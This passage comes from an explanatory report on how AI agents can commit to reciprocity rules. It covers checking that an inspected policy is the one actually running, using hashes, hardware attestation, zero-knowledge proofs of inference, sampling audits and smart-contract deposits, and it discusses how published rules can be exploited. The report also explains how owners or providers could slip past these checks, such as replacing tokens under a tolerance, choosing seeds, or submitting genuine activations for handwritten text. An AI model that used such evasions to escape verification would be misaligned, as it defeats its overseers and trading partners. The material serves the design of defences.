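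The drone model also makes assumptions about the other agents. To keep the model manageable, Farooq and Iqbal checked collisions for two drones at a time and used statistics from 1,000 recorded games to represent the others. This is reasonable for teammates running the same kind of policy, but a partner with different interests may behave differently from the recorded drones.

The proof applies to the trees, so the evidence that the networks are safe comes mainly from the 10,000 simulated games, which an overseer could have run without building any trees. The trees do make it easier to investigate the results. For example, when the drones failed to divide their roles well enough, the researchers could see from the trees that the relevant decisions depended mostly on distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range.

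### Defining what counts as defection

Someone must define the property before any of these methods can be used. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is already one of the two moves. In Coins, a designer might define defection as taking a coin of the agent's colour, and retaliation as the agent taking one of the partner's coins within $k$ steps. A verifier can check both from the positions of the players and coins. But if none of the partner's coins is within reach during those steps, even a perfect reciprocator fails the check. The designer has to add an exception for such cases and decide whether the agent should retaliate later instead.

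Other games lack such a convenient definition. In Fishery, the agent can't see its partner's catch, so a formula about what the partner did may require the agent to respond to something it couldn't know. A formula about the agent's own reward avoids this problem but may require the agent to punish a partner for bad luck.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, faced a similar problem even with agents that shared a goal. They wanted to find games in which the agents failed to coordinate, but two of their four test environments had no built-in definition of failure. In the other two, the built-in failure condition occurred in every recorded game, so it couldn't distinguish good play from bad. So they instead counted a game as a failure if its total reward fell below a threshold based on the agents' usual scores.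 They point out that a low reward doesn't show whether the agents miscoordinated or one of them played badly.

Many hybrid agents, as described earlier, use a learned estimate to judge defection. A designer could put that estimate into the formula. If $D_t$ is the network's estimate of how much the partner gained by its last move, the requirement might be

$$\Box(D_t > T \rightarrow \text{the agent withholds cooperation within } k \text{ steps}).$$

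A proof of this would show that the agent responds to its estimate, but not that the estimate is right. If the network never detected a certain kind of theft, $D_t$ would stay below $T$ and the agent would satisfy the formula without retaliating. If the network classified a harmless detour as theft, the formula would require the agent to punish an innocent partner.

Hybrid rules let a verifier separate the two questions. A model checker could treat the learned estimate as an arbitrary number and prove that the agent starts punishing when the total passes the threshold and stops after $K$ steps. This problem is small enough for existing tools. Proving that the total rises when, and only when, a partner steals a coin would require a definition of stealing that doesn't come from the network and a proof that the network's estimates match it.

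## How can a partner know that the inspected policy is the one running?

A partner can read a policy, test it and prove things about it, and still end up playing against a different one, because the owner controls the computer that runs the agent. After the inspection, the owner can load another policy or choose the moves by hand. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Less deliberate differences are also common. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a comparison of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on a coarse measure of tool use.

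### What the partner needs at each move

Suppose two companies' agents swap a batch of data every day. Sending useful data is cooperation and sending junk is defection. One company publishes its agent's policy, a hybrid in which a small trained network judges whether the partner's last batch was useful and a written rule responds in kind. The partner inspects the policy and is satisfied. From then on, the agent's move on day $t$ should be

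$$m_t = \pi(h_t, r_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the inspected policy, $h_t$ is the record of the game so far, and $r_t$ stands for any random numbers the policy uses. The owner can cheat by changing any of the three, or by sending something other than $m_t$.

A partner who has the policy, the record and the random numbers can calculate $m_t$ and compare it with the move it received. For tit-for-tat, the partner can do this by hand. The check becomes difficult if the owner keeps the network's weights secret, the agent sees things that the partner can't, or the policy is a language model too large for the partner to run.

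A partner usually gets evidence about an agent's move only when the agent makes it, after the partner has made its own. This evidence is still useful in a long game, because it shows that the agent is following the inspected policy even if nobody has defected yet. In a single large exchange it comes too late, so the partner needs something that acts before the agent's move takes effect.

### A published hash

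A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, such as the 256 bits produced by the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The owner of the data-swapping agent can use this to commit to a policy:

1. The owner puts everything that affects the agent's behaviour into a file and publishes the file's hash.
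2. The partner inspects the file, calculates the hash itself and checks that the two match.
3. All later evidence about the agent's moves refers to that hash.

The commitment made in the first step can easily leave something out. If a language model plays tit-for-tat because its prompt tells it to, the owner can change the prompt without changing a hash of the weights. The commitment described in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words.

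Hashing a policy file takes almost no computation. An owner who wants to keep the policy secret should also add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because a simple policy is easy to guess. Only 32 deterministic rules depend on just the previous round (two opening moves times $2^4$ ways to respond to that round's four possible outcomes), so anyone could hash all 32 and look for a match.

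A hash identifies a policy but does not show that the policy is running. The owner's digital signature on each move does not show this either, because it shows only who held the key. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose using a commitment to the agent's program as the agent's identity. The owner registers the commitment on a blockchain, and the agent must then prove to anyone it deals with that the program it is running matches the commitment.

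### Hardware attestation

Some chips can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, including from the computer's owner, and sign a statement about which program they are running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how AI services use this:

1. The provider publishes its source code and the hash of the program built from it.
2. The chip signs a certificate containing the hash of the program it has loaded.
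3. The client compares the two hashes before sending any data.
4. Public logs keep the certificates and code changes, so that auditors can check later what ran on a given day.

In the data swap, the partner would ask for a certificate before sending its batch. The attested program also has to check the hash of the weights it loads. Otherwise, the owner could give an approved program an unapproved network.

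Attestation needs little extra computation because the chip runs the policy as usual. Its weakness is that the partner has to take several things on trust. Song lists the chip maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Miller also describes a recent test in which a security researcher hid decoy secrets in requests to AI providers, to see whether anybody would try to use one. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only attested hardware. Three cases are too few to judge the hardware by, but they give the partner a reason to check more than the certificate.

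Many agents send requests to another company's language model instead of running their own. For these agents, Grigor and colleagues tested web proofs, in which an independent notary helps certify the transcript of an encrypted connection. A request with a web proof usually took less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The proof shows that the reply came from a particular company's server, but the partner still has to trust that company to run the right model.

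### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the partner doesn't need to trust the hardware. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes the basic arrangement, in which a provider publishes a hash of its model's parameters and attaches a proof to every answer. For the data-swapping agent, it would work like this:

1. The owner converts the policy to exact whole-number arithmetic and publishes a commitment to its weights.
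2. At each move, the owner runs the policy and records the intermediate results.
3. Proof software expresses the calculation as equations that the record satisfies only if every step was correct, and produces a proof that they hold.
4. The partner checks the proof against the commitment, the game record and the move, without seeing the weights.

The owner can also prove the calculation in pieces. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which each layer of a network gets its own proof, and a chain of hashes links each layer's output to the next layer's input. To use a false layer, the owner would have to forge a proof or find two sets of values with the same hash.

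These proofs used to be far too slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite two earlier systems, zkLLM and a compiler by Chen and colleagues, that took 13 to 44 minutes for one pass through a model or one token (a word or part of a word). Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg (2026) built one, described in *Sable*, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the other, FlashProve.

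| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM** | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass | Yes |
| **Chen and colleagues' compiler** | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | Yes |
| **Sable** | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| **FlashProve** | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over batches of 24 | Yes |

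A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The partner can check it in 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. Because Sable is not zero-knowledge, about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits policies that are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, with a reported overhead of 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), but by default each proof checks only one token. That could be enough if the agent's move is a single word, but not if the agent first writes a page of reasoning that determines the word.

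Such a proof also applies only to the whole-number version of the policy. Solberg found that Sable's version of a model picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A nearly undecided reciprocator might cooperate in one version and defect in the other, so the partner has to inspect and test the version the proof covers.

FlashProve-Next avoids this problem by checking the ordinary calculation within a tolerance, at randomly chosen points. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch cheats that save money, such as switching to a cheaper model, which affect most of the calculation. They are far too loose for a reciprocity rule, since replacing one word can turn cooperation into defection. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about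 6.6 times as much work, and would still allow that one word to change.

### Proofs for small networks

No one appears to have published how long it takes to prove the moves of a network as small as a Coins policy, so the closest figures come from other small networks. On one processor, Wang's NanoZK took about 6.3 seconds to prove the output of a small feed-forward network and 22 milliseconds to check the proof. EZKL, an existing tool, took 19.3 seconds for a similar network. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports 22.8 seconds to prove a certified property, rather than a single output, of a network with two layers of 20 units, and about one second to check the proof.

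At 6.3 seconds a move, proving all 500 moves of a game of Coins would take about 53 minutes. This estimate is probably too high, because NanoZK's feed-forward proofs have a fixed size and take equally long for smaller networks. For the daily data swap, even a 20-second proof would be fast enough. If the weights are public, the partner can recompute the move almost instantly and doesn't need a proof.

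### Checking a random sample

An owner can save time by proving only part of the calculation, as long as the partner chooses the part after the owner has committed to all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested this on a small language model whose calculation was divided into 47 chunks. The prover committed to the boundaries between all the chunks, then proved two fixed chunks and five chosen at random from the other 45. This took 22% as long as proving all 47.

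If the owner used a different model throughout, checking any one chunk would probably reveal it. But if only one of the 45 chunks is false, a partner who samples five has just a one in nine chance of finding it. If the owner repeats the trick every day, the partner's chance of catching it at least once in 20 days is $1 - (8/9)^{20}$, or about 91%.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduced the owner's work from minutes to milliseconds by not proving any complete part of the calculation:

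1. The owner commits to the value of every unit in the network, using a tree of hashes that allows any single value to be revealed and checked later.
2. The partner picks a random output unit, and the owner reveals its value and the values that feed into it.
3. The partner checks that the published weights turn those inputs into that output.
4. The partner picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the data that entered the network.

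The method worked on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, and several attempts to forge a convincing record failed. But it reveals some of the network's internal values, and its formal guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the published model. If an owner altered a reciprocator to betray its partner in one rare situation, the altered version might be too similar to the original for the guarantee to apply.

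Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the search range to find the first step where their calculations diverge, then checks only that step. This takes about 20 rounds for a million-step calculation. The data-swapping company could hire a second firm to run its policy, but the partner would have to trust that the two firms aren't colluding.

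### Telling substitution from numerical noise

An auditor who has the weights can rerun some of the agent's outputs, but reruns of a language model often differ even when the model is unchanged. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result changes slightly with the order of addition, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its top-scoring token.

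Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how large each difference is:

1. The owner and the auditor agree on a seed for the random numbers used to choose tokens.
2. The auditor feeds the agent's finished output through a trusted copy of the model. This is often three to five times more efficient than generating the text.
3. At each position, the auditor calculates a score $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$ for every possible token $i$, where $\ell_i$ is the model's preference for it, $T$ is the temperature (how much chance affects the choice) and $g_i$ is the random number fixed by the seed.
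4. The auditor subtracts the score of the token the agent used from the highest score.
5. It averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with results from machines known to be honest.

With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Using 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version that stored each weight in four bits. A variant that compares compressed records of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. However, such records show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. An owner could write "send junk" by hand, run the sentence through the model and submit a genuine record of the internal values.

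Token-DiFR is well suited to finding a persistent change of model, but a reciprocator's most important choice may depend on one token. Suppose the auditor's copy scores "useful" at 6.0 and "junk" at 2.0, and the agent chose "junk". A gap of 4 is hard to explain as rounding. If the scores are 6.00 and 5.99, the owner can plausibly blame noise, so a policy that is often close to undecided gives a dishonest owner an excuse. A written threshold can have the same problem if it is compared with a network's estimate and the two are close.

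### Deposits and smart contracts

Detecting a substitution doesn't deter it unless the owner loses something. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, which many computers run and check together so that no single owner can alter the result. It can hold a deposit for the data swap:

1. The owner pays a deposit into the contract and registers the policy's hash.
2. After each exchange, the owner submits evidence that the move followed the policy.
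3. If the evidence is invalid or late, the contract pays the deposit to the partner.

If cheating gains the owner $g$ and the check catches it with probability $d$, a deposit $D$ deters it when $dD \ge g$. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, so if the check finds a false chunk one time in nine, the deposit must be at least 18 points. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that penalties work poorly when a single act of cheating can be extremely profitable, and cite one such incident with a loss of $20 million.

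A smart contract can also carry out the rule itself. It could hold payments from both companies and release each company's payment only if the other delivered last time. This works well for tit-for-tat, which takes one line of code. A large neural network would be expensive to run this way because every computer on the blockchain has to repeat the calculation, so it is better to run the network elsewhere and have the contract check a proof that it ran correctly.

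A smart contract with no cancellation clause has no third party to buy off, unlike the bet in Schelling's house sale. But Sun and colleagues note that the operators who decide the order of transactions can see a pending move and insert their own before it. And if agents rely on a mediator to confirm what their opponents are running, an opponent could bribe the mediator to lie.

### Checking the action instead of the policy

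Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, remove the need to know which policy is running. The partner and the agent's owner agree on what the agent may do, and the agent has to prove that each action complies before it can take it:

1. The parties sign a contract in a formal language. It states conditions that must always hold, a goal, and what happens if the agent misses the deadline.
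2. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, whose software both parties check by attestation. The Airlock holds any deposit and controls all the tools the agent can use.
3. When the agent wants to act, it submits the action with a proof, written in Lean, that the conditions will still hold.
4. The Airlock checks the proof. If it is correct, the action goes ahead. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

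In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most €2,000, using only hotels rated 7 or higher. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel's rating is 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. The Airlock doesn't check why the agent chose that hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold whatever the agent is trying to do, if the Airlock works and the contract describes its tools correctly.

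For the data swap, the contract could forbid the agent from collecting the partner's batch until its own is in the Airlock. The agent could no longer take the partner's data and give nothing back, so the partner would have much less need to know the agent's reciprocity rule. But the Airlock can't check whether a batch is useful unless the contract defines "useful". If no formula can define it, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and accept its verdict as true. The contract then depends on a learned judgment, as hybrid rules do.

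Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a cryptographic version, in which an agent attaches a short certificate that its action meets an agreed condition. The method turns logic into arithmetic, with zero meaning true. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the agent cooperates on day $t$ and 0 if it defects, and let $b_t$ be the same for the partner. The agent has copied the partner's previous move on every day from the second to the $n$th exactly when

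$$\sum_{t=2}^{n} (a_t - b_{t-1})^2 = 0,$$

because squares are never negative and so can't cancel out. The looser condition

$$(a_t - 1)^2 \, b_{t-1}^2 = 0$$

means that the agent cooperates or the partner has just defected. It lets the agent forgive but not betray a cooperator. A neural network can meet either condition as well as a written program can. As Gabbay points out, a certificate doesn't show that the parties chose the right condition.

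### What these tools leave out

An agent that runs the inspected policy correctly can still betray an honest partner if it is given false information. In the data swap, the owner could falsely tell the agent that yesterday's batch was junk, and the agent would retaliate as its policy requires. The companies can prevent this if they both sign a record of each exchange and require every proof to use it. A signed record doesn't help with facts that only one side can observe, such as the number of mature fish arriving in Fishery. Song explicitly does not cover whether information from outside tools is true, and Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services work as described.

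Random numbers are an input too. If a policy cooperates 99% of the time and its owner can choose the seed, the owner needs to try only about 100 seeds on average to find one that makes it defect. The proof for that run would still be valid. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies.

The owner could also run a second, undisclosed agent. The published agent would trade fairly while the other resold the partner's data under a different name. A proof covers only the calculation it describes, so it wouldn't reveal the second agent. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, discusses the same problem for international agreements on AI development, where inspectors need separate measures to account for undeclared computation. The partner can refuse to deal with any agent that doesn't supply proofs, but it can't control what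 the owner does elsewhere.

A proof also can't make an agent act. Grigor and colleagues' system doesn't stop the host from delaying or suppressing an agent's output, so an owner could let through moves that benefit them and switch the agent off before one that would leave them worse off. The partner can treat silence as defection, but will then sometimes punish an honest company for a power cut. A deposit that returns to the partner after a deadline at least limits the loss. A reply that arrives may also be incomplete. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply the provider has cut short as valid, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should.

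A partner who accepts only the original policy's hash is protected from silent changes, but the owner then can't fix a mistake without a new inspection. They could agree that a new version takes effect only after a week's notice, during which the partner inspects it. Inspecting a new version of tit-for-tat takes a minute, but for a trained network the partner may have to repeat all its tests.

An agent that learns as it plays would need a new hash after every update. The owner could instead commit to the learning method and prove that each update followed it. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving a single training step in under a second for a network with 10 million parameters. Such proofs would show that the agent followed the agreed learning method, but would not show what it had learned.

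### What remains of the engineered rule's advantage

These tools work whether or not a person wrote the policy. A hash fixes a network's weights as firmly as it does a line of Fortran, an attested chip can run either one, and a contract can take a deposit from the owner of either. So defenders of engineered rules can't claim that only a written rule can be a commitment.

Written rules are still quicker to check, since a partner can work out tit-for-tat's moves mentally, while a network may need a proof that takes seconds or minutes. This advantage is shrinking as proofs get faster, and hybrids never fully had it because their trained parts need the same evidence as any other network.

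Proof of which policy is running also makes other evidence about learned policies more useful. Suppose an auditor has tested a network in 3,000 games. A partner who might be facing a different network can learn little from the results. With a hash and proof that the matching policy is making the moves, the partner can rely on those tests, at least in situations like the ones the auditor tried.

The engineered rule keeps one important advantage. A partner who knows it faces tit-for-tat also knows what will happen if it defects, but a partner who knows only a learned network's hash still has to find out how that network behaves.

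## Can a published reciprocity rule be exploited?

A partner who can read a rule can also search it for weaknesses, so critics say engineered rules are easy to exploit. "Exploit" can mean three things. The partner might outscore the agent. It might profit from cheating, earning more than it would from steady mutual cooperation. Or it might sabotage the agent, giving up some of its own payoff to lower the agent's.

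A partner can do some of these without the others. With Axelrod's payoffs, a partner that always defects against tit-for-tat sabotages the agent and outscores it by 5 points, but doesn't profit, because it averages about 1 point a round when it could have had 3 by cooperating. Profitable cheating is usually the most serious risk, because it tempts any partner who wants a high score, while only a spiteful or competitive one would choose the others for their own sake.

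### When nobody can outscore tit-for-tat

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, studied an opponent who knows it faces tit-for-tat and what the opening move will be, never makes mistakes and has unlimited patience. They call tit-for-tat "essentially unbeatable" if such an opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round, which is 5 points in the prisoner's dilemma. They proved that this holds in a symmetric two-player game if and only if the game is an exact potential game. Such a game has a single function that, whenever either player alone switches action, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

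For symmetric two-player games, this is equivalent to a simpler condition. If the opponent plays $x$ and the tit-for-tat player plays $y$, the opponent's lead in that round must equal $f(x) - f(y)$ for some function $f$. In the prisoner's dilemma, $f$ is 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Tit-for-tat plays $y_t = x_{t-1}$, so almost everything cancels when the leads are added up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n} \big(f(x_t) - f(y_t)\big) = f(x_n) - f(y_0) \le 5.$$

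An opponent can take a 5-point lead over tit-for-tat by defecting, but it can't do so again until it has lost that lead by cooperating while tit-for-tat defects.

The result covers every symmetric game with two actions and some games with many, including standard models of two firms choosing how much to produce, of contributions to a public good, and of two users sharing a common resource. But Duersch and colleagues give a three-action game in which it fails. The opponent cycles through the actions, and tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous one. In every three rounds, the opponent scores 1 point less than tit-for-tat, then 10 more, then 1 less, so its lead grows by 8 points per cycle without limit.

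A rule called imitate-if-better, which copies the opponent only after scoring less, is safe in that game. Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, proved that it is also unbeatable in some games with many players, such as contributing to a public good. It achieves this by permanently ending its contributions once a free-rider has outscored it. Always defecting is also unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma, so being unbeatable doesn't by itself make a rule good.

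*Tit-for-Tat Strategy as a Deformed Zero-Determinant Strategy in Repeated Games* (Ueda, 2020) shows that tit-for-tat gives both players the same long-run distribution of payoffs, not just the same average, but only if nobody makes mistakes. If a tit-for-tat agent misreads 5% of its partner's moves, a partner who always defects builds a lead that grows without limit, by an average of 0.25 points per round. That partner still averages only 1.2 points per round, compared with 2.85 for steady cooperation, so cheating remains unprofitable.

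### Extortion

Tit-for-tat forces the two players' scores to be equal. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that other rules with a one-round memory can force them to be unequal. If player X uses an extortionate rule with factor $\chi$, the long-run averages satisfy

$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1)$$

whatever player Y does. The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, so X's surplus above that level is always $\chi$ times Y's. One rule with a factor of 3 is:

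| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 1/2 |
| **Only the other player cooperated** | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

The other player's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives it 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. A player who only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will therefore tend to give in. Press and Dyson contrast this with a player who realises that the extortioner might change its rule. That player can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope of a better offer. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its rule and will not reconsider it.

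An agent can also deter extortion by publishing a fixed rule. If the agent plays tit-for-tat against an extortionate partner, tit-for-tat forces equal scores, while the partner's rule forces its surplus to be three times the agent's. Both can hold only if each player gets exactly 1 point per round. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extortioners also hold each other to 1 point. A partner who has read the agent's rule knows in advance that extortion would earn it 1 point per round instead of 3. The advantage goes to whoever visibly commits first, as in Schelling's house sale.

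Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for more rules like this, which they call "unbending": the more an extortioner demands from them, the less it earns. One group consists of generous rules. For example, an agent could always cooperate after mutual cooperation, 30% of the time after only its partner defected, 80% of the time after only it defected, and 20% of the time after both did. In the long run, this forces

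$$3 - s_{\text{agent}} = 2\,(3 - s_{\text{partner}}).$$

A partner who tries to extort this agent with a factor of 3 averages 2.2 points, and the agent averages 1.4. The partner outscores the agent but would have earned more by cooperating. No partner can profit from cheating this rule. By the equation, if the partner averaged more than 3, the agent would too, but their two averages can't add up to more than 6.

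Other simple rules are less safe. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it scored 3 or 5 and changes it otherwise. Chen and Fu found that it is unbending only if the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating with a defector total less than twice the payoff for mutual defection. Axelrod's payoffs don't meet this condition, since 5 + 0 is more than 2. A partner who has read the rule can exploit it without extortion, by always defecting. The agent then alternates between cooperating and defecting, and the partner collects 5 and 1 in turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth about 31.1 points, compared with 30 for cooperating.

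The next table gives long-run averages per round when the partner always defects. A partner who always cooperates averages 3 against each of these rules.

| Agent's rule | Agent | Partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 1 |
| **The generous rule above** | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, with two-round punishments** | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 0.5 | 3 |
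| **Unconditional cooperation** | 0 | 5 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat does worse than plain tit-for-tat here because it returns to cooperation after every punishment, even if the partner hasn't changed. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge this and suggest making each punishment more severe than the last. In their version of Coins, an agent using the rule scored −14 against a selfish partner. The partner scored higher than the agent, but far lower than it would have by cooperating.

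Publishing a rule also helps protect the partner from extortion, because a reader with all four probabilities can check by arithmetic whether a one-round rule is extortionate. A partner who has only a record of play needs a detection method like the one in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024). People may still give in to extortion when they know what they are facing. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computers that used extortionate or generous rules, and extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long and people knew their opponent was a computer. Chen and Fu cite other experiments in which people refused to cooperate fully because they considered the split unfair.

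### How much cheating does slack allow?

The rules above respond to clearly labelled moves. In richer games, designers have to leave some slack, meaning that the rule tolerates a certain amount of apparent defection before it punishes. A partner who knows that amount can defect up to the limit without being punished.

The amount a partner can exploit a published rule is easiest to calculate for consequentialist conditional cooperation, whose threshold lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the agent's cooperative average, $\rho_{CC}$, down to its exploited average, $\rho_{CD}$. Suppose the partner defects a fraction $f$ of the time and rewards average linearly. The agent's average is then $(1-f)\rho_{CC} + f\rho_{CD}$, which falls below the threshold only if $f$ is greater than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the partner can defect 5% of the time without punishment. With Axelrod's payoffs,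 it then averages 3.10 points per round and the agent 2.85. Over 1,000 rounds, the partner gains 100 points compared with always cooperating, and the agent loses 150.

This is profitable cheating, and the theorem behind the rule doesn't exclude it, because the theorem doesn't cover a partner who keeps the agent's average just above the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer also say the rule offers no general guarantee against partners who try to destroy value.

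In games where rewards don't average linearly, the 5% figure is only a guide. In Fishery, for instance, catching a young fish now means a mature one won't arrive later. The practical version of the rule is also more lenient than this calculation assumes, because it allows for bad luck.

The rule needs some slack because rewards vary even when both agents cooperate honestly. Suppose the agent's reward averages 3 per round with a standard deviation of 1. With no slack, the threshold is also 3, and an honest pair's average will be below it about half the time, however long they play. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the threshold is 2.85, and the chance that an honest partner is below it is about 23% after 25 rounds, 7% after 100 and 0.1% after 400. Halving the slack would halve the cheating it allows but raise the chance of a false alarm after 100 rounds from 7% to 23%.

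A partner who knows the rule can at least limit the damage from a false alarm. The agent cooperates again once its average reward recovers, so the partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". A partner who doesn't know the rule might retaliate instead and prolong the punishment.

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat tolerates a fixed amount of cheating rather than a percentage. If its threshold is 5 points in Coins, a partner could steal roughly five coins in a game of any length, and the agent would lose 10 points. The designer can deter cheating with more severe punishments, but these make each false alarm more harmful.

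### Rare harm and known end dates

A partner who knows that an agent judges by results can cheat in ways that seldom cause visible harm. A supplier, for example, might skip safety checks that matter only one time in ten. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's risky version of Pong, described earlier, each goal likewise had only a 10% chance of doing harm. A cheat could score six goals, and more than half the time the agent would still have lost no points ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$).

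In games of 1,000 steps, making the harm uncertain made the consequentialist agent much easier to exploit. Against a selfish partner, it scored 12.2 points less than a selfish agent would have, compared with 4.6 points less when the harm was certain. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which judges actions by their expected effects, lost only 3.1 points in the risky version.

An agent that judges by results can also punish a partner who acted fairly. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an equal split and one that rarely does. A consequentialist agent would treat someone as a defector if they chose the fair die and were unlucky. The people in that experiment also relied heavily on the outcome, so they might make the same mistake.

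A partner who knows when the game ends can also exploit a published rule. If both players reason about a known last round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes. But a fixed program doesn't work backwards from the last round, so cooperation with it need not collapse. In a 100-round game against tit-for-tat, ignoring discounting, the partner does best to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. The partner then gets 302 points, instead of 300 for cooperating throughout, and the agent gets 297.

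Consequentialist conditional cooperation loses more, because its average covers the whole game. A partner that cooperates for the first 950 of 1,000 rounds can defect in all of the last 50 without pulling the agent's average below 2.85. The owner can prevent this by hiding the end date while still publishing the rule.

### Can a selfish learner find a way to cheat?

Calculations like these cover only the ways of cheating that somebody has thought of. To look for others, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy in Coins and trained a new learner against it. They rewarded the learner only for its own score, so training favored exploiting any weakness in the fixed policy.

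The learner took every coin when playing against an unconditional cooperator. It learned the same behaviour against a selfish player, but more slowly, because that opponent left it few coins to practise on. It learned to cooperate with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and both players scored higher than a selfish pair.

This is good evidence that the rule has no obvious hole, since the learner could try anything the game allowed, but weaker evidence that it has no subtle ones. A learner of this kind might easily miss a strategy of stealing a few coins and stopping just short of the threshold, which a partner who had read the rule could work out directly. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried the experiment in Pong but couldn't get it to work because the training method became unstable at the settings they needed.

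### Would a secret threshold help?

If knowing the slack lets a partner use it up, the owner could publish the rule but keep the threshold secret. No experiment seems to have tested this with reciprocity rules. Tit-for-tat would likely gain nothing from secrecy because it has no slack. For consequentialist conditional cooperation, a fixed threshold would likely stay secret only until the first punishment, because a partner could cheat slightly more each time until the agent reacted, then ease off.

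Drawing a new threshold at random for each game works better. Suppose the owner announces that $\lambda$ will be drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1 but doesn't reveal the draw. If the partner defects more often than the draw allows, the agent defects often enough to bring its average back up to the threshold. With Axelrod's payoffs, a partner that must choose a constant defection rate in advance does best to defect about 4% of the time. It gains about 0.04 points per round, compared with 0.10 against a known $\lambda$ of 0.05.

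This protection raises the chance of a false alarm after 100 rounds in the noisy example above from 7% to about 13%, because some of the draws are very strict. The partner also can't tell during the game whether the agent punished it according to the rule or cheated, which is the problem Schelling saw in threats without a visible threshold. The owner can reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the draw before the game and revealing the draw afterwards. The partner can then check what happened, but only after the game.

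The agents that Weis and colleagues trained ended in mutual defection if they knew what kind of opponent they faced. They defected because this knowledge removed their need to learn to adapt during a game, not because they were exploiting a published rule. In the main experiment, the agents did learn to adapt, which made each of them open to extortion, and cooperation grew out of their attempts to extort each other. The result is therefore a warning about how to train agents, and gives little evidence about whether to publish a finished rule.

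### Does being unreadable protect a learned policy?

A trained network is hard to understand even if its owner discloses everything about it. An opponent can still exploit it by playing against a frozen copy many times and using reinforcement learning to find a strategy that works.

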